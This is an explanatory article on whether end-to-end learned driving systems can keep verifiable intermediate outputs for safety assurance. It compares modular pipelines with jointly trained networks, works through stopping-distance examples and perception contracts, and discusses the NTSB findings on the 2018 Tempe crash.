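# Whether end-to-end learned systems can keep verifiable intermediate checkpoints for safety assurance

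## What an intermediate checkpoint is and what makes it worth checking

An automated driving system turns sensor data into steering, braking and acceleration. Engineers build such systems either as modular pipelines or as end-to-end policies. A modular pipeline has separate stages for perception, prediction, planning and control, and each stage passes the next an output with a defined meaning, such as a list of nearby objects. Developers train an end-to-end policy as a whole to turn sensor data into either a control command or a trajectory, which is the vehicle's planned path and timing over the next few seconds. A safety assessor can compare the outputs passed between a pipeline's stages with the world. A network trained as a whole also computes many internal quantities, but its designers have given them no meaning, so the assessor has nothing to compare them with. Engineers and safety specialists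 disagree about whether such a network can keep readable intermediate outputs, and about how much an assessor could learn from those outputs about the vehicle's safety.

### What each stage of a pipeline hands on

Autoware, an open-source driving software project, publishes its interfaces field by field, so its standard pipeline is a convenient example. In the sensing stage, cameras supply colour and texture, lidar (ranging by laser) supplies distance, and radar supplies range and velocity. Perception then turns these signals into a list of objects. For each object, Autoware's *Perception* specifies the probability that it exists, a class from a list of twelve labels (car, pedestrian, animal, hazard, unknown and so on) with its own probability, a position, a velocity and an acceleration with stated uncertainties, and a shape. Prediction adds the paths the object may take, each a series of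 future positions with a confidence attached. Perception also reports the state of traffic lights, a cloud of raw obstacle points, and an occupancy grid, which divides the surroundings into cells, gives the probability that each cell holds an obstacle, and marks as unknown the cells that the sensors cannot see.

Planning combines all this with the map, the route and the vehicle's position and speed. According to Autoware's *Planning*, the output is a trajectory, a sequence of points that each have a position, a speed and an acceleration. A validator checks the trajectory before it leaves the planning component, and the planning modules also publish their reasons for stopping, slowing, shifting or turning the vehicle. Control then follows the trajectory. According to Autoware's *Control component design*, it issues a command with five values: the angle of the steered tyres, the rate at which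 that angle changes, and a target velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate of change of acceleration). Separate checkers, including automatic emergency braking, examine this output too.

When something goes wrong, an assessor can find the faulty output on record and see which stage produced it. A well-known weakness is that an error in one stage carries forward and accumulates in later stages (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024, *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*). *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) gives the example of a misread traffic light that leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision. It adds that a detector which outputs only a box and a label leaves out scene context that the planner could have used. Autoware's object message contains much more than a box and a label, but it still has no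 field for a pedestrian's glance over the shoulder.

### How developers train an end-to-end policy

The idea dates back to at least 1989, when ALVINN, a road-following network, took in a camera image of 30 by 32 points and a laser range image of 8 by 32. It passed them through 29 hidden units and output a turn direction between sharp left and sharp right. Today's networks are far larger, but developers still train them mostly by one of two methods.

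Imitation learning starts from recordings of an expert driver. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, each training example pairs what the sensors registered, o, with what the driver then did, a. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ so as to make the total error

Σ L(π_θ(o), a)

as small as possible over all the recordings, where π_θ(o) is the network's own answer and L measures how far it lies from the driver's. The method needs only driving logs, which are plentiful. Its standard trouble is covariate shift, a mismatch between the situations in training and those in use. The logs show good drivers in good positions. Once the network drifts a little from where the expert would have been, it meets situations that are rare in the logs, errs more, and drifts further.

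In reinforcement learning the policy acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward after each step, for instance for progress along the route, with a penalty for a collision. Training seeks the policy with the highest expected value of

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, a number above zero and at most one, sets how much later rewards count. The policy meets the consequences of its own mistakes, which the cloned driver never did during training. In exchange the method uses data less efficiently, and everything hangs on whether the reward describes good driving. Some developers imitate first and refine by reinforcement afterwards.

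Neither formula has a term for a pedestrian or a traffic light. Training rewards the network for the right final output, whatever internal arrangement produces it. *Autonomous driving stack architecture*, Autoware's plan for moving the project from hand-written modules to learned ones, explains that a single monolithic network therefore has no explicit traffic light or lane detection. If it represents these at all, it does so somewhere in its learned features. Developers want this design because they no longer have to decide in advance what the network may extract from the scene. The same document calls such networks hard to debug and validate because it is difficult to know what they have learned.

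Many systems called "end-to-end" are less opaque than this. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), calls the term overloaded and applies it to any system that its developers optimise as a whole for the final driving task, including systems that produce object lists or occupancy maps along the way. A network with such intermediate outputs is a structured end-to-end network, while a *pure* end-to-end policy has no readable output before the trajectory or the command. Autoware also plans a structured network, in which developers can train perception and planning together while keeping an explicit interface between the two, but version 2.0.0 of the software does not yet include it.

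### A stopped vehicle, seen through both designs

Suppose a car drives at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a vehicle that has stopped in its lane. The system takes 0.5 s to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². With speed v, reaction time t and deceleration b, the car needs

d = vt + v²/(2b) = 15 × 0.5 + 15²/(2 × 6) = 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 m

to come to rest. If the system first registers the stopped vehicle at 30 m, it has 3.75 m to spare, which the car covers in a quarter of a second.

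Each stage of a pipeline produces an output that an assessor can inspect. The object list should hold an entry of class "car", 30 m ahead, with a velocity near zero. The predicted path should show that car staying where it is. The trajectory should reach zero speed within 30 m, and the control command should specify a deceleration of about 6 m/s². The assessor can also use the stopping formula to work out how wrong each entry may be. A detector that places the vehicle 4 m too far away uses up the whole margin. A delay of 0.3 s beyond the assumed reaction time adds 4.5 m to the stopping distance, which is also too much. An error in velocity is worse. If perception reports that the stopped vehicle is moving away at 5 m/s, a planner that relies on the report will use a closing speed of 10 m/s and calculate a necessary gap of 10 × 0.5 + 10²/12, or about 13.3 m, which is about half the distance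 actually needed.

A pure end-to-end policy takes in the camera images and outputs a trajectory. From the trajectory, an assessor can read whether the planned speeds reach zero and after how many metres. But to judge whether the car stops soon enough, the assessor must get the distance to the obstacle from another source, such as a surveyed test track, a simulator or another sensor. If the trajectory continues at 15 m/s, the car hits the obstacle two seconds later, and the assessor cannot tell from the outputs whether the network missed the vehicle, took it for moving traffic, or registered it correctly and chose badly. A successful stop is ambiguous too. The network may have braked for the vehicle, or because drivers in its training data usually slowed down on that kind of road. A policy that outputs steering and brake commands directly gives the assessor even less information, because one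 braking value at one instant does not determine a stopping distance. Guan and colleagues cite this as one reason the field has moved from commands to trajectories, which other software can check for collisions and road-boundary violations.

### Why an assessor asks about the parts

Four terms recur in safety assessment. Verification checks whether a system, or a part of it, meets its written specification, for example that a detector reports stopped vehicles at 30 m with an error under one metre. Validation checks whether the system does what people need from it on real roads, and so whether the specification was right. Certification is an authority's formal decision that a system meets a given set of rules. BSI's *safety case* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary for automated vehicles, defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a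 system is "acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment". UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports the adoption of the first global rules for fully automated driving. These rules grew from a draft that emphasises the safety case, according to the law firm Sidley's commentary *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

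That definition doesn't require anyone to look inside the vehicle's software, but testing only the whole vehicle has three weaknesses. It covers fewer cases, because engineers can run a detector over recordings of thousands of stopped vehicles, in rain and against low sun, while a test car meets them one at a time. It also makes failures harder to diagnose, as the stopped-vehicle example showed. Finally, it can miss errors that cancel each other out. A detector that places every car 3 m too near can hide a planner that brakes 3 m too late, and the pair will pass every driving test until someone fixes the detector. Traditional practice addresses these problems by testing the parts before the whole. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, arranges software development as a V, in which engineers break requirements down into smaller and smaller units, then test the units,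 their combinations and finally the whole.

Evidence about parts cannot replace evidence about the whole, because modules that each meet their specification can still fail together. The parts of a safety argument also need not be parts of the software. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), which takes a vehicle with end-to-end AI as its case study, divides the argument at the top level into requirements, verification and validation, and the period after deployment. A developer whose network has no modules can also divide the argument by phase of work, but has no unit to put at the bottom of the V-model.

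### Three tests of a checkpoint

A checkpoint is an intermediate output with a stated meaning, which an assessor can compare with the world or with a requirement. It counts as evidence about the vehicle's safety only if it meets three conditions. It must be accurate, meaning that it matches the world. The driving decision must depend on it in the way its designers intended. And it must be sufficient, meaning that the safety requirement can be stated in terms of it.

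Atakishiyev and colleagues reproduce a case in which the checkpoint, a lane estimate, is inaccurate. Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, mistakes the edge markings of an exit lane for the current lane and steers right, and the car wrongly leaves the road. The steering follows the lane estimate, and the requirement "stay in your lane" can be stated in terms of that estimate, but the estimate is wrong. This is the easiest of the three kinds of failure to find, since an engineer with labelled recordings can count how often it happens.

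Failures of use are harder to spot because the checkpoint looks correct. Guan and colleagues warn that a jointly trained network may rely too much on the route or the car's own state (its speed and recent motion) and too little on what the cameras show. In ordinary driving, the last second of motion is a good guide to the next. But 30 m from the stopped vehicle, such a network might draw a correct box around it, with a correct speed of zero, and still plan a trajectory that continues the car's present motion. A perfect detection score would then be no evidence about braking. An assessor needs an intervention test, which changes the intermediate value and checks whether the action changes as it should. For example, the test could delete the box or move it 10 m closer and record how the trajectory responds.

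Whether a checkpoint contains enough information depends on the requirement being checked. Even a flawless object list cannot support the rule that a car must slow down where a parked van could conceal a child, because the list holds only what the sensors have detected. The occupancy grid can support this rule because it marks unseen cells as unknown. Autoware's cloud of obstacle points records that something is there but not its shape or velocity, so it cannot support a rule about giving way to a moving cyclist. Guan and colleagues note that networks that represent the scene as a set of objects may also miss small or unusual obstacles and the texture of the road. The 26.25 m stopping distance also depends on how hard the car can brake on the road surface, which the object list leaves out. If the surface allows only 5 m/s² of braking, the car needs 7.5 + 22.5 = 30 m, and the margin is gone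 even though every entry in the list is right. No amount of labelled data will reveal that a field is missing, so someone has to find the gap by thinking through the hazards.

### Where a checkpoint can sit

A checkpoint's value depends heavily on its place in the system. The strictest place is a bottleneck, where all information about the scene must pass through the checkpoint to reach the later stages. In a conventional pipeline, the object list and the signals beside it together form a bottleneck, and concept bottleneck models apply the same idea to trained networks. A bottleneck only partly settles the question of use. Any information the planner receives about the stopped vehicle has come through the checkpoint, but the planner also receives the car's own speed and the route, and may rely on those. In a network trained as a whole, the values in the bottleneck can also come to carry information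 beyond their stated meaning, which is known as leakage. Accuracy still has to be measured. Sufficiency matters more here than anywhere else, because anything the bottleneck omits is unavailable to both the planner and the assessor.

A side output is a readable output that the network computes from its internal state but does not use in the driving decision. The map of detected objects on a passenger's screen may be one. Developers often train such outputs because the additional task improves the features that the planner also uses. Guan and colleagues distinguish signals that serve only during training from interfaces that remain visible when the vehicle drives, and ask developers to report which are which. Even a visible side output can be removed from the running system without changing how the car drives, so a side output is not guaranteed to pass any of the three tests. An assessor can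 measure its accuracy, but has to establish separately that the trajectory depends on the same information.

As a middle course, many structured networks pass on both the decoded output and embeddings, which are learned vectors with no assigned meaning. The planner receives "car, 30 m, stationary" along with a few hundred numbers that may encode the same information, more, or something else. This is attractive for performance because the pedestrian's glance over the shoulder can now reach the planner. The drawback for assurance is that the planner can use the checkpoint but does not have to. How much it relies on the readable part depends on training, and only an intervention test will show this. This placement also does not guarantee that the checkpoint will pass any of the three tests. It does make sufficiency less of a concern for the planner, since information missing from the readable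 part may still arrive through the embeddings, but the assessor cannot read it there.

A checkpoint can also feed a runtime check, a separate mechanism that accepts, alters or rejects a proposed trajectory while the vehicle drives. Autoware plans a "safety guardian" that compares a learned driving model's trajectory with the output of dedicated perception modules, which can use lidar and radar where the driving model relies on cameras. The current release does not include this stack. It also leaves disabled a related library that the project has written to reject trajectories that break vehicle limits, traffic light rules or certain map boundaries. If a check calculates that the car needs 26.25 m to stop and rejects any trajectory that starts braking later, the object's position affects what the vehicle does, although we still don't know whether the driving model used that position. The checkpoint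 must also contain enough information to apply the check's rules, or the engineers could not have written them. It may still lack information about hazards that the rules don't cover, and it may be inaccurate. If it omits a stopped vehicle, the check will approve a trajectory straight through it.

Written reasoning is the newest placement for a checkpoint. Vision-language-action models, which combine image processing with a language model, can produce text such as "slowing for a stopped vehicle ahead" along with the trajectory. A person can read this text without any training, and it can include things for which no engineer provided a field. But placing the checkpoint here doesn't ensure that the text is true or that the trajectory depends on it. Guan and colleagues list mismatches between explanation and action, and weak grounding in distances and speeds, among the risks of these models.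 The weak grounding bears on sufficiency, because "slowing for a stopped vehicle" fits both a car that will stop in 26 m and one that will stop in 32 m.

### Where the positions part

Some engineers conclude that safety-critical driving needs separate modules with tested interfaces, because only then can an assessor check each part against its own specification. Others consider intermediate outputs a distraction. They argue that hand-chosen interfaces discard information a good driver needs, and that a policy should be judged by its behaviour over enough varied driving. Builders of structured end-to-end networks take a middle position. They want both joint training and readable stages, and some distil an existing pipeline into a single network by training the network to reproduce what the pipeline computes. Another group would accept an opaque driving network and rely on an independent check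 of its trajectory to show that it is safe. Guan and colleagues suggest that the useful question is where to place the interfaces that must stay stable for safety, debugging and evaluation. That is fair, but it doesn't resolve the hard disagreements about whether the driving decision uses the checkpoint that the assessor reads, whether a written explanation can ever count as a checkpoint, whether good component scores go with safe driving, how much the added structure reduces performance, and what a certifier should accept from a system whose parts have no specification.

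## The case for separate modules with tested interfaces

Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to car makers, and Aurora, which builds self-driving trucks, both argue for systems made of parts that engineers can test one at a time. Both companies use machine learning. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes a blend of end-to-end learning and purpose-built algorithms, in which engineers refine perception, planning and actuation separately. Urmson (2024) accepts in *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving* that no set of logical rules can settle when to take a small gap in the next lane, and Aurora's system learns such judgements from expert drivers. Both companies oppose using a single network whose internal quantities have no stated meaning. With separate parts, they argue, engineers can specify what each part must achieve, check it with far less data, and find the faulty one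 when the vehicle makes a mistake.

### Dividing a requirement among the modules

In the stopped-vehicle example the car had 3.75 m to spare, and engineers can divide that margin between the modules. If perception is allowed to place the vehicle up to 2.25 m too far away, 1.5 m remains. The car covers that distance in 0.1 s, so planning and control together may add at most 0.1 s to the assumed reaction time. One team can test the detector against the 2.25 m limit without a planner, and another can test the planner on recorded object lists. The car stops in time if both limits hold, the brakes deliver 6 m/s², and the detector registers the vehicle at 30 m.

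A target failure rate can also be divided among modules, but each module's target is then stricter than the target for the whole system. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale* estimates from US mileage and accident figures that human drivers have one injury accident in about 50,000 hours. Mobileye's target with car makers is 10 million hours between failures, according to Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024), in *Autonomous decisions*. If a failure in any of four stages can cause a crash, the four rates add up, so with an equal split each stage may fail only once in 40 million hours. Modular designs compensate with redundancy. For instance, a camera and a radar can detect vehicles independently, so that both must miss a vehicle before the car is in danger.

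### A perception contract for the braking example

A perception contract sets out how wrong a perception module may be, given the true situation, if the rest of the system is to stay safe. Suppose the contract for the braking example is that the measured distance m never exceeds the true distance d by more than 10%, or m ≤ 1.1d. The system starts its braking response when m falls to 28.9 m. At that moment

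d ≥ 28.9/1.1 ≈ 26.27 m,

which is just over the 26.25 m that the car needs. The car stops in time whatever network produced the measurement, as long as the contract holds.

This proof assumes that measurements arrive continuously. If the detector reports ten times a second, the car travels 1.5 m between readings, so the threshold has to rise to 1.1 × (26.25 + 1.5), or about 30.5 m. The contract must also rule out missed detections, which produce no m. It also needs a lower limit on m, because a detector that reported every distant vehicle as 5 m away would satisfy m ≤ 1.1d but make the car brake needlessly in front of following traffic.

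With separate modules, an assessor can treat each of the three tests of a checkpoint as its own manageable job. The assessor checks accuracy by counting the readings that fall outside the limit. The braking rule uses the measured distance because engineers wrote it that way. The stopping formula shows that the distance is sufficient for this requirement, at a known speed and on a road surface that allows the assumed braking.

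### What published proofs cover

*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the general definition of a contract M, which assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of permitted readings and must meet two conditions. *Conformance* requires the real perception system's reading to lie in M(x) for every state and environment under consideration. *Correctness* requires the controller and vehicle to stay within the safe region whenever the readings come from M(x). If both conditions hold, and the states under consideration include all those the vehicle can reach, the real system is safe in those environments. Engineers call this assume-guarantee reasoning, because the proof about the controller rests on an assumption about perception that separate evidence has to guarantee.

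*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) first checks the controller as if perception were perfect, which exposes any errors unrelated to the neural network. It then computes the weakest assumption, the least demanding condition on the network's outputs under which the whole system still meets its requirement. The method doesn't establish whether the network always satisfies that condition, but engineers can monitor the condition while the system runs or turn it into specifications for training and testing.

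*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), an early work on contracts, analyses lane keeping in a car that uses LaneNet, a network that finds lane markings in camera images, to estimate its distance from the lane centre and its heading relative to the lane. The analysis assumes a straight road. Li and colleagues applied the method to a harder case, an aircraft that lands by camera. Their simulated aircraft starts 2.3 km from the touchdown point, and real perception code finds key points on the runway and calculates the aircraft's position from them. Their algorithm searches for lighting conditions under which the proof succeeds and discards the rest.

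After twelve rounds of refinement, the algorithm had a set of conditions for which it could prove that every permitted reading kept the aircraft in the safe region. The aircraft stayed in that region in all 30 simulated landings within those conditions, but left it in eight of ten simulations outside them. The method also revealed a hazard that a tester could easily overlook. At certain low sun angles, glare hid the runway's key points although the ambient light was close to normal. In a second study, a drone flying through gates had no violations in 20 simulations inside the proven conditions, but had violations in 19 of 20 outside them.

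The weak point is that readings don't always conform to the contract. In the landing study, 92.4% of the sampled readings fell within it, and the proof does not cover the other 7.6%. At ten readings a second, a reading would fall outside the contract about every 1.3 seconds. A single bad reading rarely causes a crash, but a proof that assumes there are none doesn't establish how many are tolerable. Li and colleagues used about 40,000 samples to establish 90% conformance with high confidence. An assessor would need almost seven million independent samples with no violations, drawn from the conditions the vehicle will meet, to show with the same confidence that violations occur less than once in a million readings. Consecutive video frames are far from independent, and Li and colleagues list a change in conditions after deployment as a limitation.

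Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use the idea while the vehicle drives. The true state is then unknown, so they run the contract backwards, from a reading to all the states that could have produced it. In the braking example, a reading of 28.9 m is compatible with any true distance from 26.27 m upwards, and the controller acts on the most dangerous of these. The correction prevented the violation in 33 of 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios in which the original system had violated its safety requirement. It added only 2.8% to the average completion time. They attribute the 12 remaining failures to imperfect conformance. Their backwards contract is itself a neural network trained on data, so part of the uncertainty has moved from the detector to the correction.

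### The sample-complexity argument

The claim that separate modules need much less data rests on a short mathematical paper from Mobileye, *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016). In the paper's setup, a system must fail on a random example with probability at most ε. Validating it by recording only whether the whole system succeeded takes on the order of 1/ε examples. A system with a failure probability of 2ε fails on average once in 1/(2ε) examples, so a much smaller test cannot distinguish it from an acceptable system.

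Their way round this is to describe a dangerous failure as several events that must all happen together. For example, the camera must miss a vehicle, the radar must miss it, and the vehicle must be in a dangerous position. Call these events z₁ to z_T, and suppose that the earlier events make each later one at most c times as likely as it would otherwise be. The probability of the combined failure g is then bounded by

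P(g) ≤ cᵀ × P(z₁) × P(z₂) × … × P(z_T).

With three events of probability 10⁻⁶ each and c = 1.1, the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Nobody could test a whole system to that level, but an assessor can estimate each factor from a feasible amount of data. Suppose neither the camera nor the radar misses anything in ten million random examples. The paper's formula then limits each detector's miss rate to about 3 × 10⁻⁶, with 99.9% confidence overall, and the rate of simultaneous misses to about 10⁻¹¹. Testing the whole system on ten million examples without a failure would only limit its failure rate to about 3 × 10⁻⁶. The gap grows exponentially with the number of events, which is why the paper claims an exponential saving.

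The rate of simultaneous misses depends heavily on c. Suppose some vehicles have a shape that defeats both sensors, so that the radar misses half of the vehicles that the camera misses. The rate could then be as high as 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, hardly better than one detector alone. This is hard to rule out with data, because confirming that c is close to 1 would require checking the radar's performance on roughly a million camera misses. At one miss in about 330,000 examples, that means hundreds of billions of examples. The reduction in test data therefore depends on assuming near-independence, and that assumption has to rest on engineering knowledge of how the sensors fail.

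Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua defend their assumptions by arguing that a vehicle in a dangerous position is close and so easier to detect, and that rare kinds of vehicle are more often at the roadside than straight ahead. This is plausible for a tractor but less so for a person crossing where the designers expected nobody. The final step of the proof adds a term for failures of the whole system when every module has worked properly. They take this term to be close to zero, giving a sudden tyre explosion as an example, but it also includes every case in which modules that each work properly fail in combination. Bounding the term from data alone brings back the 1/ε problem.

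The paper also compares modules with a network that learns only from pairs of sensor data and commands, but many networks now learn from additional data. In their 2024 article, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz describe a network with one output for vehicle control and another for the surrounding road users, and acknowledge that it is still technically end-to-end. Because the second output learns from every tractor on the roadside, the network needs fewer examples of tractors in its path. The argument about training data therefore supports using intermediate labels, which a structured end-to-end network can also do. The argument about validation data applies less easily to such a network. If the control output can ignore the list of road users, a correct list does not rule out a collision, and the probabilities can no longer simply be multiplied.

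More recent theory has found a smaller gap in a related setting, where a model applies the same learned step T times, as a language model does when it reasons. According to *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026), a learner trained on every step needs a number of examples that does not grow with T, for a broad range of models, while one trained only on final answers needs a number that grows at most in proportion to T. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) restates a proof that proportional growth is sometimes unavoidable. But *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a case where the final answer after two steps is the same whichever rule produced it, so learning the answer takes no examples while learning the step takes many. These theorems are about training and about one repeated step, so they don't refute the 2016 validation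 argument, but they do count against any general law that learning the parts takes exponentially fewer examples.

### Aurora's proposals, rankings and fixed rules

Aurora's first argument for readable stages is that they make faults easier to repair. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Transparency*, imagines a vehicle that fails to move off at a green light. Engineers with a pure end-to-end policy can only look for more training data, retrain, and hope the fault goes away. With readable stages, they can ask whether the system detected the light, read its colour correctly, expected another driver to run a red light, or made a poor decision from correct information. They can then fix the stage that failed and test the repair.

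Bagnell also argues that readable stages make verification efficient, because a test of the traffic-light model doesn't have to cover every possible behaviour of the surrounding vehicles. If there are 20 relevant appearances of the light, 20 arrangements of traffic and 20 road layouts, testing every combination takes 8,000 cases, while testing each factor separately takes 60. The saving shrinks when the factors interact, for example when a lorry in the next lane hides the light. Bagnell claims an exponential reduction in data but gives no measurements, so for now this is an engineering argument from a company with a commercial interest in it.

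Aurora chooses the vehicle's path with what it calls a proposer-ranker design, which Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, explains. The system generates many candidate trajectories, leaving out any that the truck could not physically follow. It ranks the rest, starts to follow the best one, and repeats the process many times a second. The ranking comes mostly from human driving. Under the maximum-entropy model that Aurora uses, a trajectory τ in a scene s has the probability

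P(τ | s) = exp(r(s, τ)) / Σ exp(r(s, τ′)),

where r is a learned score and the sum runs over all the candidates. Training adjusts r so that the trajectories which expert drivers actually chose become the most probable.

Engineers add fixed rules, or invariants, for behavior they don't want to leave to learning. The truck must stay on the roadway, stop at red lights, and never avoid one collision by causing another. Mobileye uses formal rules for safe distance in a similar way. These rules matter most in rare situations, such as a vehicle coming the wrong way along a motorway, where recordings of expert drivers are scarce or the experts make mistakes. The rules must refer to readable quantities. As Bagnell points out, nobody can write "don't depart the roadway" for a system that has no notion of a roadway. Urmson expects that developers of pure end-to-end systems will eventually patch the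 systems' outputs with one ad hoc rule after another.

In the stopped-vehicle example, the candidates might include braking in the lane, moving into the next lane, and carrying on at 15 m/s. A rule against collisions removes the option of carrying on, as long as the object list contains the stopped vehicle. An assessor can run an intervention test by deleting the vehicle from the list and watching the ranking change. But the choice between braking and changing lanes depends on the learned score, and on Urmson's own account of lane changes, nobody can write down the right answer. Component tests can verify the ranking's inputs and the rules that limit it, but assessors have to watch the vehicle drive to find out whether the ranking reflects good judgement.

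Aurora's commitment to readable outputs is also looser than the name "Verifiable AI" suggests. In a footnote, Bagnell calls the choice between explicit internal predictions and embeddings that capture the same information an important implementation detail. The choice matters a lot to an assessor, because engineers have to decode an embedding before anyone can compare it with the actual light.

### What the Tempe crash shows about logged outputs

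On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, investigated. The vehicle had a modular system, and its log recorded how the system classified the pedestrian and the path it predicted for her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
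|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

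The NTSB could use these records to reconstruct the failure almost step by step. The sensors had detected the pedestrian early enough for the car to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 74 m from the point of impact and travelling at about 20 m/s. It needed only about 52 m to stop, even allowing for half a second's reaction time and the system's own limits on how hard and how abruptly it could brake. But the system predicted that she would stand still or travel along the next lane, so it did not brake. It did not place her in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact, when stopping would have required harder braking than its design allowed. The system then suppressed braking for another second, a feature that Uber had added to prevent false alarms. If the car had used a pure end-to-end policy, investigators would have had the video and the trajectory, but very little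 evidence of how one led to the other.

The same outputs helped to cause the crash. Whenever the classification changed, the system discarded the object's tracking history and predicted its path without it. The system assumed no goal for an object classed as "other" and treated it as stationary. It had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and it never classified the woman crossing as a pedestrian. *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, observes that the rapidly alternating classes left the system without reliable information about her trajectory. Her logged positions showed her walking towards the car's lane, but the interface between classification and prediction discarded that movement.

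The system reported no sensor or software failure during the trip, and it dropped the history by design, so each module could have passed a test against its own specification. The interface lacked a requirement, for example that an object's estimated velocity must be kept when its label changes. To write that requirement, someone has to consider what happens when the labels are wrong. The case also counts against the 2016 paper's assumption that road users in dangerous positions are easier to recognise, since the unusual crossing put the pedestrian in danger and was also something the system had no category for.

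Defenders of separate modules can fairly cite the targeted repair that Uber's readable design allowed after the crash. Uber changed the software to keep the tracking history after a reclassification and removed the suppression period. According to Uber's simulation of the same crash, the new version would have recognised the pedestrian at about 88 m and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. However, a company's own simulation of one crash is weak evidence of how its software would handle another unusual case. The NTSB also looked beyond the software. The safety operator had been looking down for most of the last six seconds before impact. Transport Topics' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture* quotes the board's chairman, who called the failures of both system and operator symptoms of an ineffective safety culture.

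### What a fixed interface loses

The Tempe crash illustrates the main objection to modular design, that a fixed interface discards information and passes errors on. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz concede that their list of road users, lanes and obstacles loses information and may describe reality too poorly, which limits what the system can do. They count this as bias, an error that no amount of data removes. They argue that in return the list reduces variance, the error that comes from learning too much from too few examples, and that end-to-end developers have to reduce variance with enormous quantities of driving data.

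They illustrate the difficulty with a system that fails once in a million hours because of 1,000 equally rare situations. To reduce this to one failure in ten million hours, engineers must eliminate about 900 of them. A fleet of a million cars, each driving an hour a day, would at first meet one such situation a day, so they estimate the work would take about three years. This estimate favors the end-to-end side, because the fleet meets the remaining situations less often as their number falls. Allowing for this gives more than six years. They admit that nobody knows how rare situations are distributed. A modular system can also fail in rare situations, including any that require a field its interface lacks.

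Engineers can handle inherited errors in a modular system by measuring them and designing for them. A perception contract specifies how large an error the controller should expect. In *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack*, Hawasly, Sadeghi and colleagues (2022) describe how the British company Five fed realistic perception errors into its simulations to see how planning copes with flawed object lists. They also report a readable prediction module, built from decision trees, that matched the accuracy of deep-learning methods at recognising where other vehicles are heading. Engineers could check its properties with an automated theorem prover. The result covers only this narrow task in four urban scenarios, and Hawasly and colleagues still consider interpretability necessary but not sufficient for safe prediction.

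Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz cited Waymo, which operates driverless cars, as proof that a well-engineered system's bias can be small enough. That example now supports them only in part, because Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes components that exchange learned embeddings and train together end to end, with objects and road features as additional structured outputs for validation. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz themselves propose adding a subsystem that bypasses the list of road users where it lacks enough detail. This would help the car react to things the list has no field for, and the list would no longer be a bottleneck.

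## The case for judging the whole policy by its behaviour

Mobileye would add a way to bypass its list of road users when the list has too little detail. Tesla and Wayve, a London company that supplies driving software to car makers, use no hand-designed list between perception and planning. Each trains one large network to turn sensor data into motion and bases its safety claim mainly on how the car drives.

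### Why Tesla gave up its modules

Tesla used to build a modular system, which its engineers found easier to debug. Elluswamy (2025), who leads Tesla's AI team, explains in *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* why the company replaced it. His first reason is that human values are hard to write into code, and his standard example is a large puddle on a two-way road. The car can drive through it or move briefly into the oncoming lane, and the better choice depends on the puddle, the view ahead and the traffic. Engineers would have to put a number on each of these, whereas the drivers in the training data have already weighed them.

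Braking raises the same problem. If the car in the stopped-vehicle example detects the vehicle at 100 m instead of 30 m, it can brake at a gentle 1.2 m/s² straight after its reaction time, or keep its speed and brake at 6 m/s² near the end. It stops in time either way. Which is good driving depends on what people prefer, and the stopping formula doesn't account for that.

In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) also objects to the interface between perception and planning. In his clips, one Tesla waits for the last chicken to cross a road, and another reverses and drives around some geese that are standing still. He asks whether engineers are supposed to build a "chicken leg detector". In a modular system, the interface would need a field for what a bird intends to do.

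Aurora also learns such judgements from expert drivers, but it keeps the inputs to the learned ranking readable. The puddle example is therefore stronger evidence against hand-written planning rules than against readable perception. The bird example is a better argument against readable perception, because the interface leaves out the relevant information.

Joint training is supposed to solve this. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes Elluswamy's explanation that "gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs". Suppose the early part of a network, with parameters θ, computes a quantity z from the images, and the later part turns z into an action a. If L is the error in the action, training adjusts θ in proportion to

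∂L/∂θ = (∂L/∂a) × (∂a/∂z) × (∂z/∂θ).

The middle factor measures how strongly the action depends on z. Training corrects a wrong distance to the stopped vehicle because the error changes the braking, but it doesn't correct the same error for a car parked down a side street, which has no effect on the action. A detector trained separately usually treats both errors alike and uses some of its capacity on distances that don't matter. However, training on the action alone keeps an internal quantity accurate only as far as the action needs it, which is a drawback for an assessor.

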